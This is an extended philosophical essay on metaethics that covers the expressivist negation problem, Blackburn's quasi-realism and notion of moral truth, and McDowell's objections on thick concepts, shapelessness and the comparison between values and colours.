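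The review of Schroeder's *Being For* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains why an expressivist cannot treat "murder is not wrong" as expressing disapproval of not murdering. That attitude already goes with "not murdering is wrong", which means something different. The proposal would have made it easy to explain why "murder is not wrong" conflicts with "murder is wrong", as long as disapproval resembles belief and intention, which conflict when their contents do.

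Tolerance is a more natural candidate, and Blackburn had used it in 1988. But if tolerating murder just means not disapproving of it, then someone who finds murder acceptable is no different from someone who has never considered it. If tolerance is instead a separate attitude, the expressivist has to explain why nobody can coherently both disapprove of murder and tolerate it. Different attitudes towards the same thing do not always conflict in this way, since a child may both love a dog and fear it.

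Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, two American philosophers, take it as basic that the attitudes expressed by "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" are inconsistent. They treat endlessly many more complicated pairs of sentences the same way. Critics doubt that a theory with so many basic inconsistencies explains anything. Mabrito (2018), in *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?*, argues that Horgan and Timmons's solution, which attaches "not" to the predicate to form its contrary, is incomplete.

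Schroeder told 3:AM Magazine that negation is only the simplest case of a general problem about structure. Tense is another case. "Jon thought that murder is wrong", "Jon thinks that murder was wrong" and "Jon thinks that having murdered is wrong" differ in meaning, but "Jon disapproves of murder" again has one place too few to mark all three differences.

### Gibbard's plans

Gibbard developed a more systematic logic than Blackburn's. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he treated normative judgements as states of mind akin to planning. Imagine a complete plan, which settles what to do in every situation that anyone could be in. Nobody has a plan like this, but someone who makes a moral judgement rules some complete plans out. Gibbard pairs each plan with a possible world so that he can treat ordinary beliefs in the same way. Leaving out the worlds, and simplifying his account of "wrong",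 the argument about lying works like this:

| Complete plans | Does accepting "lying is wrong" rule them out? | Does accepting "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" rule them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject both acts | No | No |
| Reject lying, allow getting him to lie | No | Yes |
| Allow lying, reject getting him to lie | Yes | No |
| Allow both acts | Yes | No |

Someone who accepts both premises has ruled out every plan except those that reject both acts. If she then denies the conclusion, she rules these out too and has no complete plan left to adopt, which brings her mistake much closer to a logical one.

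The scheme also covers a Jon who finds murder acceptable, since he rules out every plan that rejects murder. The American philosopher James Dreier suggested in 2006 that to explain this, expressivists need to distinguish indifference from indecision. A man indifferent between tea and coffee is content with either, while an undecided man has not made up his mind, but neither plans to have tea. The distinction is built into Gibbard's complete plans, because they can allow an act as well as require or reject it. So the scheme represents the difference without explaining what it consists in. A realist could also use the scheme, by treating the plans as rival theories about which acts have the property of wrongness.

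### Schroeder's assessment and his repair

Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, argued that Gibbard, Dreier, and Horgan and Timmons had all failed to explain why "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent. He thought that expressivists should explain moral inconsistency in the same way as inconsistency between ordinary beliefs, without relying on clashes between different kinds of attitude. Believing that it is raining and believing that it is not raining involve the same kind of attitude, and they clash because their contents cannot both be true.

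On his repair, to think that murder is wrong is to be *for blaming* people for murder. This wording has the extra place for "not" that Unwin found missing. If Jon thinks that murder is not wrong, he is for *not* blaming people for murder. Being for blaming and being for not blaming are the same attitude towards incompatible things.

The repair needs further assumptions once it has to cover sentences that mix moral and ordinary claims. For "not" and "if" to work the same way throughout, ordinary beliefs must also be cases of being for something, so to believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if it is green. Even this does not handle ordinary negation, and Schroeder had to add that the believer is also for *not* proceeding as if grass is not green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ironic that expressivists, who began by dividing moral from descriptive language,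 end up with one practical attitude behind both. Schroeder expected more trouble with tense and with words such as "might", "must", "all" and "some". The summary of his book *Being For* (2008) concludes that it is far from clear whether expressivism even could be true.

### Replies to Schroeder

One response is to say that moral words describe something as well as express an attitude. Suppose Ann disapproves of exactly those acts that cause suffering. On one hybrid theory, her "lying is wrong" both describes lying as causing suffering and expresses disapproval of acts that do, and the description explains most of the logical relations between moral sentences. But if Ann's attitudes change halfway through an argument, "wrong" changes its meaning, and the argument again commits the fallacy of equivocation that Geach identified. A neighbour with different attitudes may also mean something different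 by "wrong". Some hybrid theorists avoid these problems by fixing one description for all speakers, but they then have to say which description it is.

*Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* offers a reply closer to pure expressivism. It argues that the same puzzle arises outside ethics and disappears once we find a hidden "every" or "some". Take "Jon thinks it never rains in Lima". A theorist who treated "never" as indivisible would have no place for the "not" needed to express, as the negation of "never", Jon's thought that it *sometimes* rains. But "never" amounts to "on every day, not", and the missing "not" goes before "every". Similarly, "forbidden" may amount to "on every acceptable course of action, not". This puts "not" in the right place, but the expressivist must still explain what it is for Jon to regard a course of action as acceptable, which brings back the contrast between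 indifference and indecision.

The best reply since 2008 takes "not" to express disagreement with a state of mind, and Schroeder himself gave a version of this reply in 2011. If Jon thinks that murder is not wrong, he disagrees with disapproving of it. This distinguishes him from someone who has never considered murder and from someone who disapproves of not murdering. The account also covers ordinary beliefs, since to think that grass is not blue is to disagree with the belief that it is blue. "Not" therefore has one meaning throughout the language, which is more than Blackburn claimed in 1988.

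Schroeder was answering van Roojen, who had shown that if a conditional expresses an attitude, some simple sentence might express the same one. If the predicate of that sentence is "wrong", the argument about whistling counts as valid. Schroeder proposed "false" instead, which makes the matching sentence "It is false that lying is wrong and getting your little brother to lie is not wrong". This is equivalent to the conditional on the reading of "if" that logicians commonly use, so the consequence that looked absurd is correct.

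This account assumes without explanation that nobody can coherently be in a state of mind and also disagree with it. Shiller, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, observes that expressivists have given up many of the explanations available to those who think that language represents the world, and must replace them. But realists need a similar assumption. A novelist can imagine that it is raining and then imagine that it is not without being inconsistent, even though the contents are incompatible. Incompatible contents make two attitudes clash only if the attitudes are of the right kind, and realists have to assume or explain that belief is of that kind. One general assumption about disagreement seems no worse, and it is much better than an endless list of separate ones.

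Schroeder did not claim to have a finished theory. In ordinary logic, someone who denies that lying is not wrong is committed to thinking that lying is wrong. On the new account, disagreeing with someone's disagreement with a judgement should therefore commit one to the judgement. But someone who doesn't think that eating meat is wrong can still object when others dismiss vegetarianism. The account also has difficulty with hope, because it takes the words "that lying is wrong" to refer to a state of mind. Believing that lying is wrong means being in that state, but hoping so must be some attitude *towards* it, and it would be surprising if belief and hope differed this much. Expressivists now have a plausible account of why moral judgements can be inconsistent, which Schroeder said in 2008 they lacked, but they still have no complete account of moral language.

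### Truth as the limit of improvement

Even with a working logic, Carol could not yet call her judgements true. In *Spreading the Word*, Blackburn constructed a notion of truth from something his theory already contained, which is the practice of criticising sensibilities. Carol can improve hers by learning more about the farmers, by imagining Ann's position or by removing a conflict between her attitudes. Suppose that she took every possible opportunity for improvement. Blackburn gave the name M* to the set of attitudes she would end up with, and his proposal was:

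> A moral judgement is true if and only if the attitude it expresses belongs to M*.

On this account, Carol can be wrong. She can condemn Bob for staying at home and still admit that she might stop condemning him if she improved. Andy Egan later argued that the account leaves out moral errors that no improvement would correct. Blackburn earns Carol the right to speak of truth by first explaining, without appealing to moral facts, how some attitudes can be better than others.

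His definition relies on the word "improvement", which is a term of praise. Blackburn cannot explain an improvement as a change that brings people closer to the moral truth, because he is using improvement to explain truth. He also cannot define it neutrally as any change that results from better information, since a torturer who learned more about pain might become a more effective torturer. Whether a change is an improvement is therefore a moral question, and Carol has to answer it with the standards she already has. So M* does not reduce moral truth to something non-moral, but it shows how someone who starts with only attitudes can make sense of being mistaken.

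Successive improvements might also never settle on one view. A village might alternate forever between strict and lenient views of promises, each change correcting a fault in the view before it. Disapproval of Bob belongs to M* only if, after some point, no further improvement would remove it.

Blackburn himself raised the possibility of attitudes improving in two different directions. His example came from Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), in which a man's favourite author is Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. If the young man's taste and the older man's are both as good as they could be, "Ovid is better than Tacitus" belongs to one perfected set of attitudes and its opposite to another, so no single M* makes either of them true.

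He answered that anyone who discovers such a fork has found another opportunity for improvement. If the young man sees that the older man's taste is as good as his own, he should stop insisting that Ovid is better. He should conclude that the two writers are of equal merit and that he prefers Ovid because he is young. The older man should draw the matching conclusion about himself. Their judgements then agree, though they still read different books.

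This works for Ovid and Tacitus because both men can settle on a more modest judgement, but the parties to a moral dispute may not be able to. Suppose that Carol and a neighbour have equally improved sensibilities, but Carol would forbid Bob to leave Ann's harvest for an afternoon to sit with a lonely friend, and the neighbour would permit it. If both conclude that neither view is better and that Bob may therefore do as he likes, Carol has adopted her neighbour's view, because there is no midpoint between forbidding an act and permitting it.

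Blackburn can reply that as long as Carol thinks Bob must stay, she won't regard her neighbour's sensibility as equally good, so she will never see a fork. But this shows only that nobody can recognise a fork while holding one of the two opposing views. There might still be one, as Sharon Street later argued using the example of creatures whose needs are very unlike ours. In a 2006 paper, Blackburn treated the matter as a practical one. Hossein Khani reports in *Blackburn's Wittgenstein* that Blackburn advised people who are undecided between two judgements to keep gathering evidence, in the hope that enough effort can settle any question. Carol does well to inquire with that hope, but it isn't evidence that every moral question has one answer.

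### The fast route to truth

By the early 1990s Blackburn was distinguishing two ways of earning the right to realist language. The slow route deals separately with each way of speaking that seems to require realism, as he had done in explaining what conditionals mean for an expressivist. The fast route starts with the word "true". It relies on minimalism, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1927. If minimalism is right, anyone entitled to say "Lying is wrong" may also say "It is true that lying is wrong", without mentioning M*.

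If moral sentences can be true, "if" and "not" may seem able to work in ethics exactly as they do elsewhere. *Minimalism and quasi-realism* uses this point against Blackburn, who thought that philosophers should compare theories by their advantages and disadvantages. A minimalist has no difficulty with moral sentences inside conditionals, but an expressivist does, so the work on trees and higher attitudes looks unnecessary.

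Dreier invented the word "hiyo" to show why it may be needed after all. People first shout "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention, and later come to say "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence has the grammar of a statement, and a minimalist can add that "Bob is hiyo" is true if and only if Bob is hiyo. Yet nobody knows what it would mean to say "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about". To understand it, we would need to know what it is to *think* that Bob is hiyo, as opposed to calling out to him. Minimalism about truth does not explain that, so an expressivist who wants to explain moral conditionals has to describe the state of mind of thinking that lying is wrong.

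The fast route therefore depends on at least part of the slow one. Blackburn saw them as complementary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that fast-track quasi-realism "can benefit from the security provided by slow-track". The slow route shows that moral sentences behave enough like other statements for the word "true" to apply to them, and minimalism then explains why the word adds no further commitments. But the less commitment such words carry, the harder it is to say how Blackburn differs from a realist, a problem that later critics pressed.

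### If everyone approved of kicking dogs

Blackburn holds that the judgement that kicking dogs for fun is wrong expresses an attitude, but he denies that the wrongness would therefore disappear if everyone came to enjoy the sight. He thinks that anyone who draws that conclusion has made a moral mistake.

Blackburn treats "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we approved of it" as a moral judgement, which rejects any sensibility that lets approval decide the matter. A person who accepted "If we approved of kicking dogs, it would be right" would have such a sensibility. Her judgement would vary with other people's opinions of kicking dogs, so she could settle the question with an opinion poll. Most people disapprove of this sensibility because they think that what matters is the dog's pain, and the dog would suffer just as much if everybody approved.

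This separates him from the subjectivist, who takes moral judgements to be about people's attitudes. On Blackburn's view, Carol's attitudes explain why she makes a judgement, but the judgement is not about them. He can agree with the psychological claim, which is probably true, that if the villagers had grown up among cruel people, they would not have thought it wrong to kick dogs. But he rejects the moral claim that kicking dogs would then not have been wrong.

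Some acts are wrong only because of what people feel about them. Whether it is wrong to call a neighbour by a nickname depends partly on whether he minds, and someone with a good sensibility takes his reaction into account. People decide whether feelings matter in a particular case by thinking morally about it, as one would expect if claims of mind-independence are moral claims.

Blackburn applied this reading in 2006 to an imagined world whose inhabitants think it right to kick dogs for fun. As Hossein Khani explains, Blackburn holds that what they do is wrong, because the scenario provokes our condemnation. He sees no defect in using our own attitudes to judge these people, since nobody can reach a verdict without using the parts of the mind that reach verdicts.

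A realist may feel that this evades her question. She asked whether the wrongness would still be there if all the attitudes changed, and Blackburn has answered by expressing another attitude. He thinks she has confused two questions. If she is asking whether it would be wrong to kick dogs in that world, she is asking a moral question, and he gives the same answer she does. If she is asking why people think so, he can explain it in terms of needs, trust and upbringing. He doesn't accept that there is a third question that can be answered without making a moral judgement or explaining one.

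The inhabitants of the imagined world can also claim that their moral views are mind-independent. They can say that kicking dogs would be fine even if everyone came to condemn it, and thereby reject our sensibility as firmly as we reject theirs. Blackburn would tell them that they are mistaken and are ignoring the dog's pain.

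## McDowell's first objections and two meanings of objectivity, 1979 to 1985

Blackburn's verdict on these people assumes that they could know everything we know about the dog and differ from us only in attitude. McDowell doubted that moral judgements always divide into a neutral grasp of the facts and a reaction to them, and he argued against the division in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) and "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). Non-cognitivism is the view that moral judgements are not beliefs about how things are, and expressivism is one form of it.

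### Seeing what a friend needs

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from a kind person, who acts kindly when the situation requires it and because the situation requires it. She must therefore be aware of the requirement, and McDowell compares this reliable awareness to a perceptual capacity. His opponent replies that perception alone does not move anyone to act. On this view, a kind person also needs a desire, and if she claims to perceive a requirement, she is only projecting that desire onto the world.

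Suppose Carol is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. She stays and talks to him. The opponent can explain this by citing a belief (her friend is in trouble) and a desire (she wants her friends to be well). But the same belief and desire could explain her staying even if she thought she ought to be somewhere else. To understand her staying as an act of kindness, we also need to know why her friend's trouble struck her as the fact that mattered that evening. McDowell called this the perception of salience. He thought that in a fully virtuous person the salient fact silences the considerations on the other side, so Carol, if fully virtuous, would not see the fun she was missing as any reason to go.

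His opponent has to split this perception into a neutral belief and a separate desire. Carol's concern for her friends cannot be the desire, because she has it even on evenings when something else matters more. The remaining candidate is her whole view of how to live. But McDowell agreed with Aristotle that nobody can write such a view down as a set of rules, since applying the rules mechanically will always seem wrong in some case. We can understand Carol's view of how to live only by learning how she sees particular situations, so we cannot first identify the view and then separate it from what she sees.

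This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to specify the desire independently, but it is less clear whether it shows that the perception and the desire are one state. A man's taste in music is still a taste even if nobody can describe it except by playing the records he likes.

McDowell also has to explain why two people can apparently see the same thing and act differently. The depressed man who knows he ought to visit his mother but feels nothing seems to see what any loving son would see. McDowell borrowed Aristotle's suggestion that when people fail to act well, a desire to do something else has clouded their view of the situation. The depressed man may have no such desire, so McDowell would have to say the depression itself keeps him from seeing the situation properly.

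### Continuing a series

If no rule determines what kindness requires, Carol might seem to be deciding afresh in each case rather than applying one concept. McDowell replied with an example from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and thinks he is still doing the same thing. McDowell argued that we gain no confidence that people will continue correctly by supposing, as we are inclined to, that anyone who understands the instruction has a mental mechanism that guarantees the right continuation. Our only evidence for the mechanism is what the pupil has written so far, which also fits a mechanism that goes astray at 1000.

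McDowell agreed with the American philosopher Stanley Cavell that we go on in the same way because we share interests, feelings and a sense of what is similar to what. Cavell called this a "whirl of organism". The thought that mathematics rests on nothing firmer produces a kind of vertigo, and McDowell called the idea that rules are rails that keep us on course "a consoling myth". If arithmetic depends on shared responses and is still objective, the fact that moral concepts depend on them doesn't show that morality is not objective.

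People almost never disagree about how to add 2, whereas moral arguments often end with someone saying "But don't you see?" McDowell conceded that mathematics has no hard cases of this kind, but denied that this makes it independent of shared responses. He seems right, but the difference still matters, because when Carol and her neighbour disagree about whether Bob may leave the harvest to sit with a lonely friend, their responses differ where they need to agree. McDowell's argument removes one reason for thinking that their question has no answer, but it does not show that there is one. He did not claim that every moral question has a single right answer.

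### An outsider and the word "cruel"

The 1981 paper applied these ideas to particular moral words. Philosophers now call concepts *thick* if they seem to describe and evaluate at once, as cruelty, courage and selfishness do, and *thin* if they are very general, like good and wrong. Williams popularised the term *thick* in 1985, and McDowell did not use it.

An anthropologist wants to learn how the villagers use the word "cruel". They apply it to kicking a dog for fun, to joking about drowning in front of a woman whose husband drowned, and to reading a struggling pupil's essay aloud in a voice of mock admiration. They don't apply it to a vet who sets a dog's leg without an anaesthetic because she has none, or to a policeman who tells a man that his wife has died. The anthropologist then has to predict whether they will call it cruel when a man's friends all promise to come to his birthday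 party but secretly agree to stay away. The description "causes pain" would also cover the vet, and "causes bodily injury" would leave out the joke to the widow. If the anthropologist has no idea why the villagers mind these acts, he may see only a list of unrelated ones.

Philosophers call a class of things *shapeless* in neutral terms if nobody can say in those terms what its members have in common. Shapelessness is a problem for anyone who analyses "That was cruel" as "That had features A, B and C" plus an expression of disapproval, because if cruelty is shapeless, there are no such features for the disapproval to attach to.

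Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's reasoning in four premises. Applied to cruelty, they are roughly:

1. People who call acts cruel are applying a genuine concept, which they can apply correctly or incorrectly.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, every genuine concept picks out a kind of thing that exists independently of anyone's values.
3. An outsider could learn to recognise any such kind without trying to understand the villagers' concerns.
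4. No outsider could learn to recognise cruelty in this way.

It follows that non-cognitivism is false. Ayer and Stevenson would have avoided this conclusion by denying that moral words express genuine concepts. Hare accepted that they do, but thought that an outsider could always learn to apply them. He imagined a hard-bitten person who does not value kindness but can recognise the qualities others call kind, and so can predict which new cases they will call kind. As Blomberg points out, this misses McDowell's argument. McDowell agreed that the outsider need not share the villagers' values, but denied that the outsider could predict what they would say without even trying to make sense of those values.

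Williams similarly held that an observer must imaginatively grasp the point of a moral concept but need not accept it. Blomberg complains that neither philosopher explained the difference between grasping such a point and accepting it. An atheist may be very good at telling what believers will find blasphemous, which seems to be a case of grasping the point without accepting it. But this example doesn't explain the difference, and Hare could say that the atheist has simply learned a complicated description.

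The argument about the pupil also fits awkwardly with the third premise. Gerald Lang pointed out in 2001 that if past use never settles future use, an outsider cannot be sure of applying a word correctly to new cases, even if people have always applied it to one natural kind. McDowell's case is therefore clearer if we keep the two arguments apart. The example of adding 2 is meant to show that a genuine concept does not require a formula. The example of the anthropologist is meant to show that some moral concepts have no neutral formula.

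### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn answered in the same 1981 volume. He accepted that an outsider might be unable to predict how people will apply a word like "cruel", but denied that this counts against projectivism. Human reactions are complicated, and we can't assume in advance that everything that provokes the same reaction has some other feature in common. If Dan feels homesick when he smells tar, hears a certain hymn or eats rye bread, we would need to know a good deal about him to predict what will affect him next, but we wouldn't infer that these things share a quality only he can perceive. Likewise, an outsider may find no pattern in what people call "cruel" only because the tendency to react that way is itself irregular.

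McDowell had anticipated that a non-cognitivist might accept shapelessness, but thought that doing so would create a serious problem. Without a common feature to respond to, a person who uses a moral word might merely be venting feeling, "a kind of sounding off". This would not explain how moral words can be misapplied. Carol can misapply the word "cruel", whereas Dan does not misapply a concept when he feels homesick at the smell of tar.

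Blackburn replied that people can go on in the same way without finding a feature that all the cases share. As Blomberg quotes him, "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". If Carol condemns the teacher who mocked the pupil's essay but excuses the friends who stayed away from the party, she should be able to say what makes the difference. This is the same demand for consistency that Blackburn used to explain supervenience.

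But any two acts differ in some way. The teacher mocked the pupil on a Tuesday and the party was on a Saturday, and Carol needs her existing sense of cruelty to judge this difference irrelevant. Blackburn can accept this, because he thinks people always rely on other moral standards when they examine one. So he and McDowell agree that people correct their use of "cruel" from within a shared practice. They still disagree about whether people are correcting a perception or an attitude, and the shapelessness argument does not settle that.

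The argument also does not refute Blackburn's comparison of a sensibility to a device with inputs and outputs. In each case, one can describe in neutral terms what Carol learned and then describe her reaction, even if cruelty is shapeless and one cannot give a neutral description of all the cases that would produce that reaction. Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, argued in 1998 that a natural creature could still master a shapeless class. He compared such a creature to connectionist models, computer networks that learn to classify things from examples without an explicit rule. If cruelty really is shapeless, the argument is therefore a serious problem for Hare's theory but not for Blackburn's.

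### Whether thick words can come apart

In "Through Thick and Thin" (1992), Blackburn questioned whether the attitude is part of a thick word's meaning. One of his examples is "fat" said with a sneer, which he wrote as "fat↓". A doctor and a sneerer can agree about who is fat, and the contempt comes from the sneerer's tone. Blackburn also thought it dangerous to suppose that whenever someone applies a thick word correctly, they state an evaluative truth that gives people reasons to act. Racial slurs are as thick as "cruel", but there are no racist truths. People can apply "chaste" very precisely without having discovered that anyone ought to be chaste.

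McDowell can agree that some outlooks are prejudices that reveal nothing. But he then needs a way to distinguish these from those that do, and applying a community's words fluently isn't enough. He could say that people make this distinction using the rest of their moral understanding, which is very close to what Blackburn says about criticising sensibilities.

In *Ruling Passions*, Blackburn treated "funny" and "gross" as shapeless, but thought that "cruel" and "courageous" each had a fairly definite descriptive range. Suppose we say that "cruel" applies to someone who knowingly causes suffering and either enjoys it or is indifferent to it. This covers the kicker and leaves out the vet, who minds hurting the dog. But a surgeon who has long since stopped feeling anything about his patients' pain need not be cruel. To leave him out, we would have to take "indifferent" to mean something like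 "caring less than he should", and the description would no longer be neutral.

The same difficulty arises for selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that a selfish person must give herself a certain degree of priority over others, which is hard to specify without saying that it is too much. If we remove the contempt from "fat↓", we still have a description of a person's size, but it is much less clear what is left of "selfish" once we remove the criticism.

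Blackburn returned to the question in "Disentangling Disentangling" (2013). Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducible, as Blackburn's opponents do, is committed to shapelessness, and therefore to holism and particularism. Holism here is the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, and particularism is the view that morality does not depend on general principles. Kirchin's 2017 book argues against dividing thick concepts into thin and neutral parts, but a review in *Mind*, *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, notes that he did not claim to have a knockdown argument. McDowell has the stronger case on "selfish" and probably on "cruel", but Blackburn can give up neutral definitions of these words without giving up projectivism.

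### Two meanings of "objective"

In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell agreed with Mackie that when people find an act cruel, it seems to them that they are noticing something about it. He thought that non-cognitivists deny this because they assume in advance that a fact could not have an internal connection with the will, and not because they have looked carefully at the experience.

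McDowell distinguished two things that philosophers may mean when they call a quality objective:

- **Describable without mentioning human responses:** one can fully explain what it is for a thing to have the quality without saying how the thing affects people.
- **There to be encountered:** the quality is really there for people to notice, and is not an illusion produced by the experience of seeming to notice it.

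Some qualities are objective in both ways and some in only one:

| Quality | Describable without mentioning human responses? | There to be encountered? |
|---|---|---|
| The roundness of an apple | Yes | Yes |
| The redness of the apple | No | Yes |
| The length of a dagger that someone hallucinates | Yes | No |

Philosophers since John Locke have called qualities such as shape *primary* and qualities such as colour *secondary*. On McDowell's account, to be red is to be such as to look red to people with normal sight in normal light, so we cannot understand what redness is without mentioning how red things look. But an apple shut in a cupboard is still red, because it would look red if somebody took it out. A white plate does not become red by looking red under a red lamp. People can overlook a colour or be wrong about it, as one would expect if colours are there to be encountered.

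Mackie's argument from queerness works only if these two kinds of objectivity coincide. We cannot describe a value that makes demands on people without mentioning human responses. From this Mackie inferred that no such value is there to be encountered, and that people who seem to encounter one are projecting their own feelings. If the apple's redness can depend on human responses and still be there to be encountered, his inference is invalid.

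Mackie did not accept this view of colour. Following Locke, he thought people ordinarily make a mistake about colours too, supposing that redness as they see it is on the apple's surface in the way its shape is. McDowell thought it gratuitous to accuse people of this mistake. A greengrocer who learned that nothing in an apple's skin resembles her sensation of red would probably go on calling the apple red, and would not think she had misled her customers. This example favours McDowell, although it is hard to be sure what people believed about colour before they learned any science.

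### Causing a response and meriting one

McDowell thought the analogy between values and colours was imperfect, because a red thing causes certain experiences, while a valuable thing *merits* a certain response. He explained the difference with fear. Suppose that everyone in a village is terrified of grass snakes, which are harmless. The snakes cause fear in all normal villagers but do not merit it. Colour has no similar gap, because if grass snakes looked red to everyone with normal sight in normal light, they would be red.

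The idea of merit gives McDowell his own account of mind-independence. He can say that kicking dogs for fun would merit condemnation even if nobody condemned it. *McDowell, Williams, and Intuitionism* contrasts this account with the view that value is a disposition to elicit a certain response. If an object merits a response, someone who responds that way is responding as she rationally ought to. Both accounts allow that values and responses can only be understood together, a view McDowell developed in 1987.

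The idea of merit also brings back much of what Mackie found queer. Mackie did not dispute that cruelty causes disapproval in most people, but he denied that anything in the world demands disapproval, and "merits" seems to mean much the same as "demands". The comparison with colour shows that a quality can involve human responses without being an illusion. But colours do not merit responses, so the comparison cannot show that merit is part of the world.

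López de Sa (2006), in *Values vs. secondary qualities*, finds a related tension in McDowell's paper. He argues that on one interpretation McDowell vindicates realism but does not really answer Mackie, while on another he answers Mackie but puts realism at risk. López de Sa describes Mackie's target as including the claim that, necessarily, we would desire anything good under suitable conditions of reflection. In his reply, McDowell says that imagining a world where we lack the capacities to recognise values does not refute this claim, because Mackie was attacking the idea of something that is there to be recognised. The reply clarifies how McDowell understood the connection between values and desires, but it does not explain how merit differs from the demand that Mackie rejected. For that, McDowell relied on his criticism of the belief that facts cannot make demands.

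### McDowell on Williams

McDowell had already suggested in 1979 that this belief came from "a philistine scientism". He argued that we cannot consider only scientific evidence when asking whether reality contains only what science can discover, because that would assume the answer. He developed the criticism in "Aesthetic Value, Objectivity, and the Fabric of the World" (1983), where he discussed Williams's absolute conception.

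Williams had started from the thought that knowledge is of what is there anyway. McDowell pointed out that, on one reading, this gives no reason to exclude values. An apple's colour is there anyway in the sense that the apple has it whether or not anyone is looking, and a painting's beauty may be too. To exclude colour and beauty, Williams would need the stronger claim that what is there anyway must be intelligible from no particular point of view. Moving from the weaker claim to the stronger one repeats Mackie's confusion of two kinds of objectivity.

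McDowell also doubted that we could use science to leave every point of view behind. Scientists learn their particular methods and standards of evidence from earlier scientists, and when they judge a method reliable, they rely on other parts of the same inherited practice. In his view, we have no position outside the practice from which to confirm that it shows us reality as it is in itself.

Williams could answer that investigators with a quite different history might still arrive at the same physics. McDowell's criticism does not undermine Williams's contrast between agreement in science and agreement in ethics, so it works less well against him than against the blunt premise that we can learn what is objective only from a complete scientific description.

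### Blackburn's list of differences

Blackburn's "Errors and the Phenomenology of Value" appeared in the same 1985 volume in memory of Mackie as McDowell's paper on colour. Kodama, in *サイモン・ブラックバーン「錯誤と価値の現象」*, a Japanese commentary on the paper, sets out six differences that Blackburn saw between moral qualities and secondary qualities. They amount to the following:

| Point of comparison | Colours | Moral qualities |
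|---|---|---|
| Dependence on other qualities | Scientists discovered it, and someone can call a rose red without knowing about it. | Anyone who calls a person good must understand that his goodness depends on his other qualities. |
| Failure to notice | Scientists can study defects of the eye. | Moral blindness is a defect of character, and not a subject for science in the same way. |
| A change in everyone's responses | If blue things came to look red to everyone, there would be no more blue things. | If everyone came to accept cruelty to animals, people would be worse and cruelty would still be wrong. |
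| Variation between societies | There is little, and people seldom dispute colours. | There is much more, and dispute is often part of the subject. |
| Effect on action | People may see a colour and not care about it. | Moral judgements are essentially practical. |
| Relation to a role | A thing is simply red. | Someone may be good as a father or as a commander. |

Some of these points are weaker than others. "Good" often needs completing with a role, but "cruel" does not. The difference about changed responses is the most important, and it would refute the view that wrongness is whatever normal people are disposed to condemn. But McDowell had rejected that view when he said that values merit responses. Merit also explains why moral qualities are practical, and why people must base moral judgements on other features of a case, since someone who thinks an act merits condemnation should be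 able to say which features make it do so.

Blackburn's main complaint was that the word "perceive" explains nothing in ethics. The shape of a plate affects our eyes and so causes us to judge that it is round. With colour, we learn how our sight compares with other people's, and we call a thing red if most people would call it red in good light. Blackburn thought that moral qualities do not cause judgements as shapes do, and that agreement cannot settle what is wrong, since a whole society may become corrupt.

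McDowell replied to this kind of complaint by saying that a good explanation depends on what we want to know. Suppose Ann is afraid of the farm's bull and Dan is afraid of a grass snake. We could explain both fears by their upbringing and what happens in their brains. But if we want to know whether Ann's fear makes sense, we should be told that the bull is dangerous and merits fear, which we cannot say of the snake. McDowell thought we undermine this explanation if we add that nothing in the world really merits fear.

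As Kodama explains, Blackburn objected that we may also want to know how creatures in a natural world came to fear things or to have a morality. If someone asks why we think that human happiness is good, it does not help her much to hear that it *is* good. This criticism is fair if McDowell has no other answer, and Blackburn's story about farmers and promises does offer her some explanation. Blackburn can also agree that the bull merits fear, since he thinks he is as entitled as anyone to make that judgement. McDowell can accept a history of how people came to have their fears, as long as he denies that it explains everything there is to explain about them.

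Kodama doubts that Blackburn's criticism is decisive. He suggests that McDowell would accuse Blackburn of treating every theory of moral perception as if it were Moore's or Plato's, on which people detect values much as they detect shapes. He also notes that the dispute depends on how to understand Locke's distinction between primary and secondary qualities, which Blackburn did not examine in the paper. Blackburn listed ways values differ from colours, but he did not show that colours are illusions.

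## McDowell's 1987 case against projection

Blackburn had complained that talk of perceiving values explains nothing. In *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, a lecture he gave at the University of Kansas, McDowell (1987) asked whether talk of projecting them explains any more. He shared Blackburn's low opinion of intuitionism, the kind of realism that says the world contains extra moral facts, which people detect with a special faculty. He also accepted that nobody may simply assume that moral judgements can be true. But he denied that agreeing with Blackburn on these points commits anyone to projectivism.

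The lecture is mainly about what the British philosopher David Wiggins called valuations, such as "That was a cruel joke", rather than decisions about what to do, such as "I must stay and help". Valuations are the judgements people most naturally call true, because they seem to report something about the thing judged, in this case the joke. For the same reason, a projectivist will find them the easiest to explain as feelings people have spread onto the world.

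### Earning the word "true"

Blackburn seems to contradict himself, since he starts by denying that moral sentences state anything that could be true and finishes by calling some of them true. He could have avoided the contradiction by giving "true" two meanings, but he did not want to. McDowell's explanation is that Blackburn rejects truth only when nobody has earned the right to it. Intuitionists say that people detect wrongness much as they see shapes, but they have not earned the comparison with sight because they cannot explain how people do this.

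Blackburn tries to earn a notion of moral truth from the fact that we criticise sensibilities. Nobody seriously criticises a preference for vanilla ice cream, so it would be odd to call such a preference true. McDowell read Blackburn as drawing some of the standards for moral criticism from the purposes of ethics, such as cooperation and social order.

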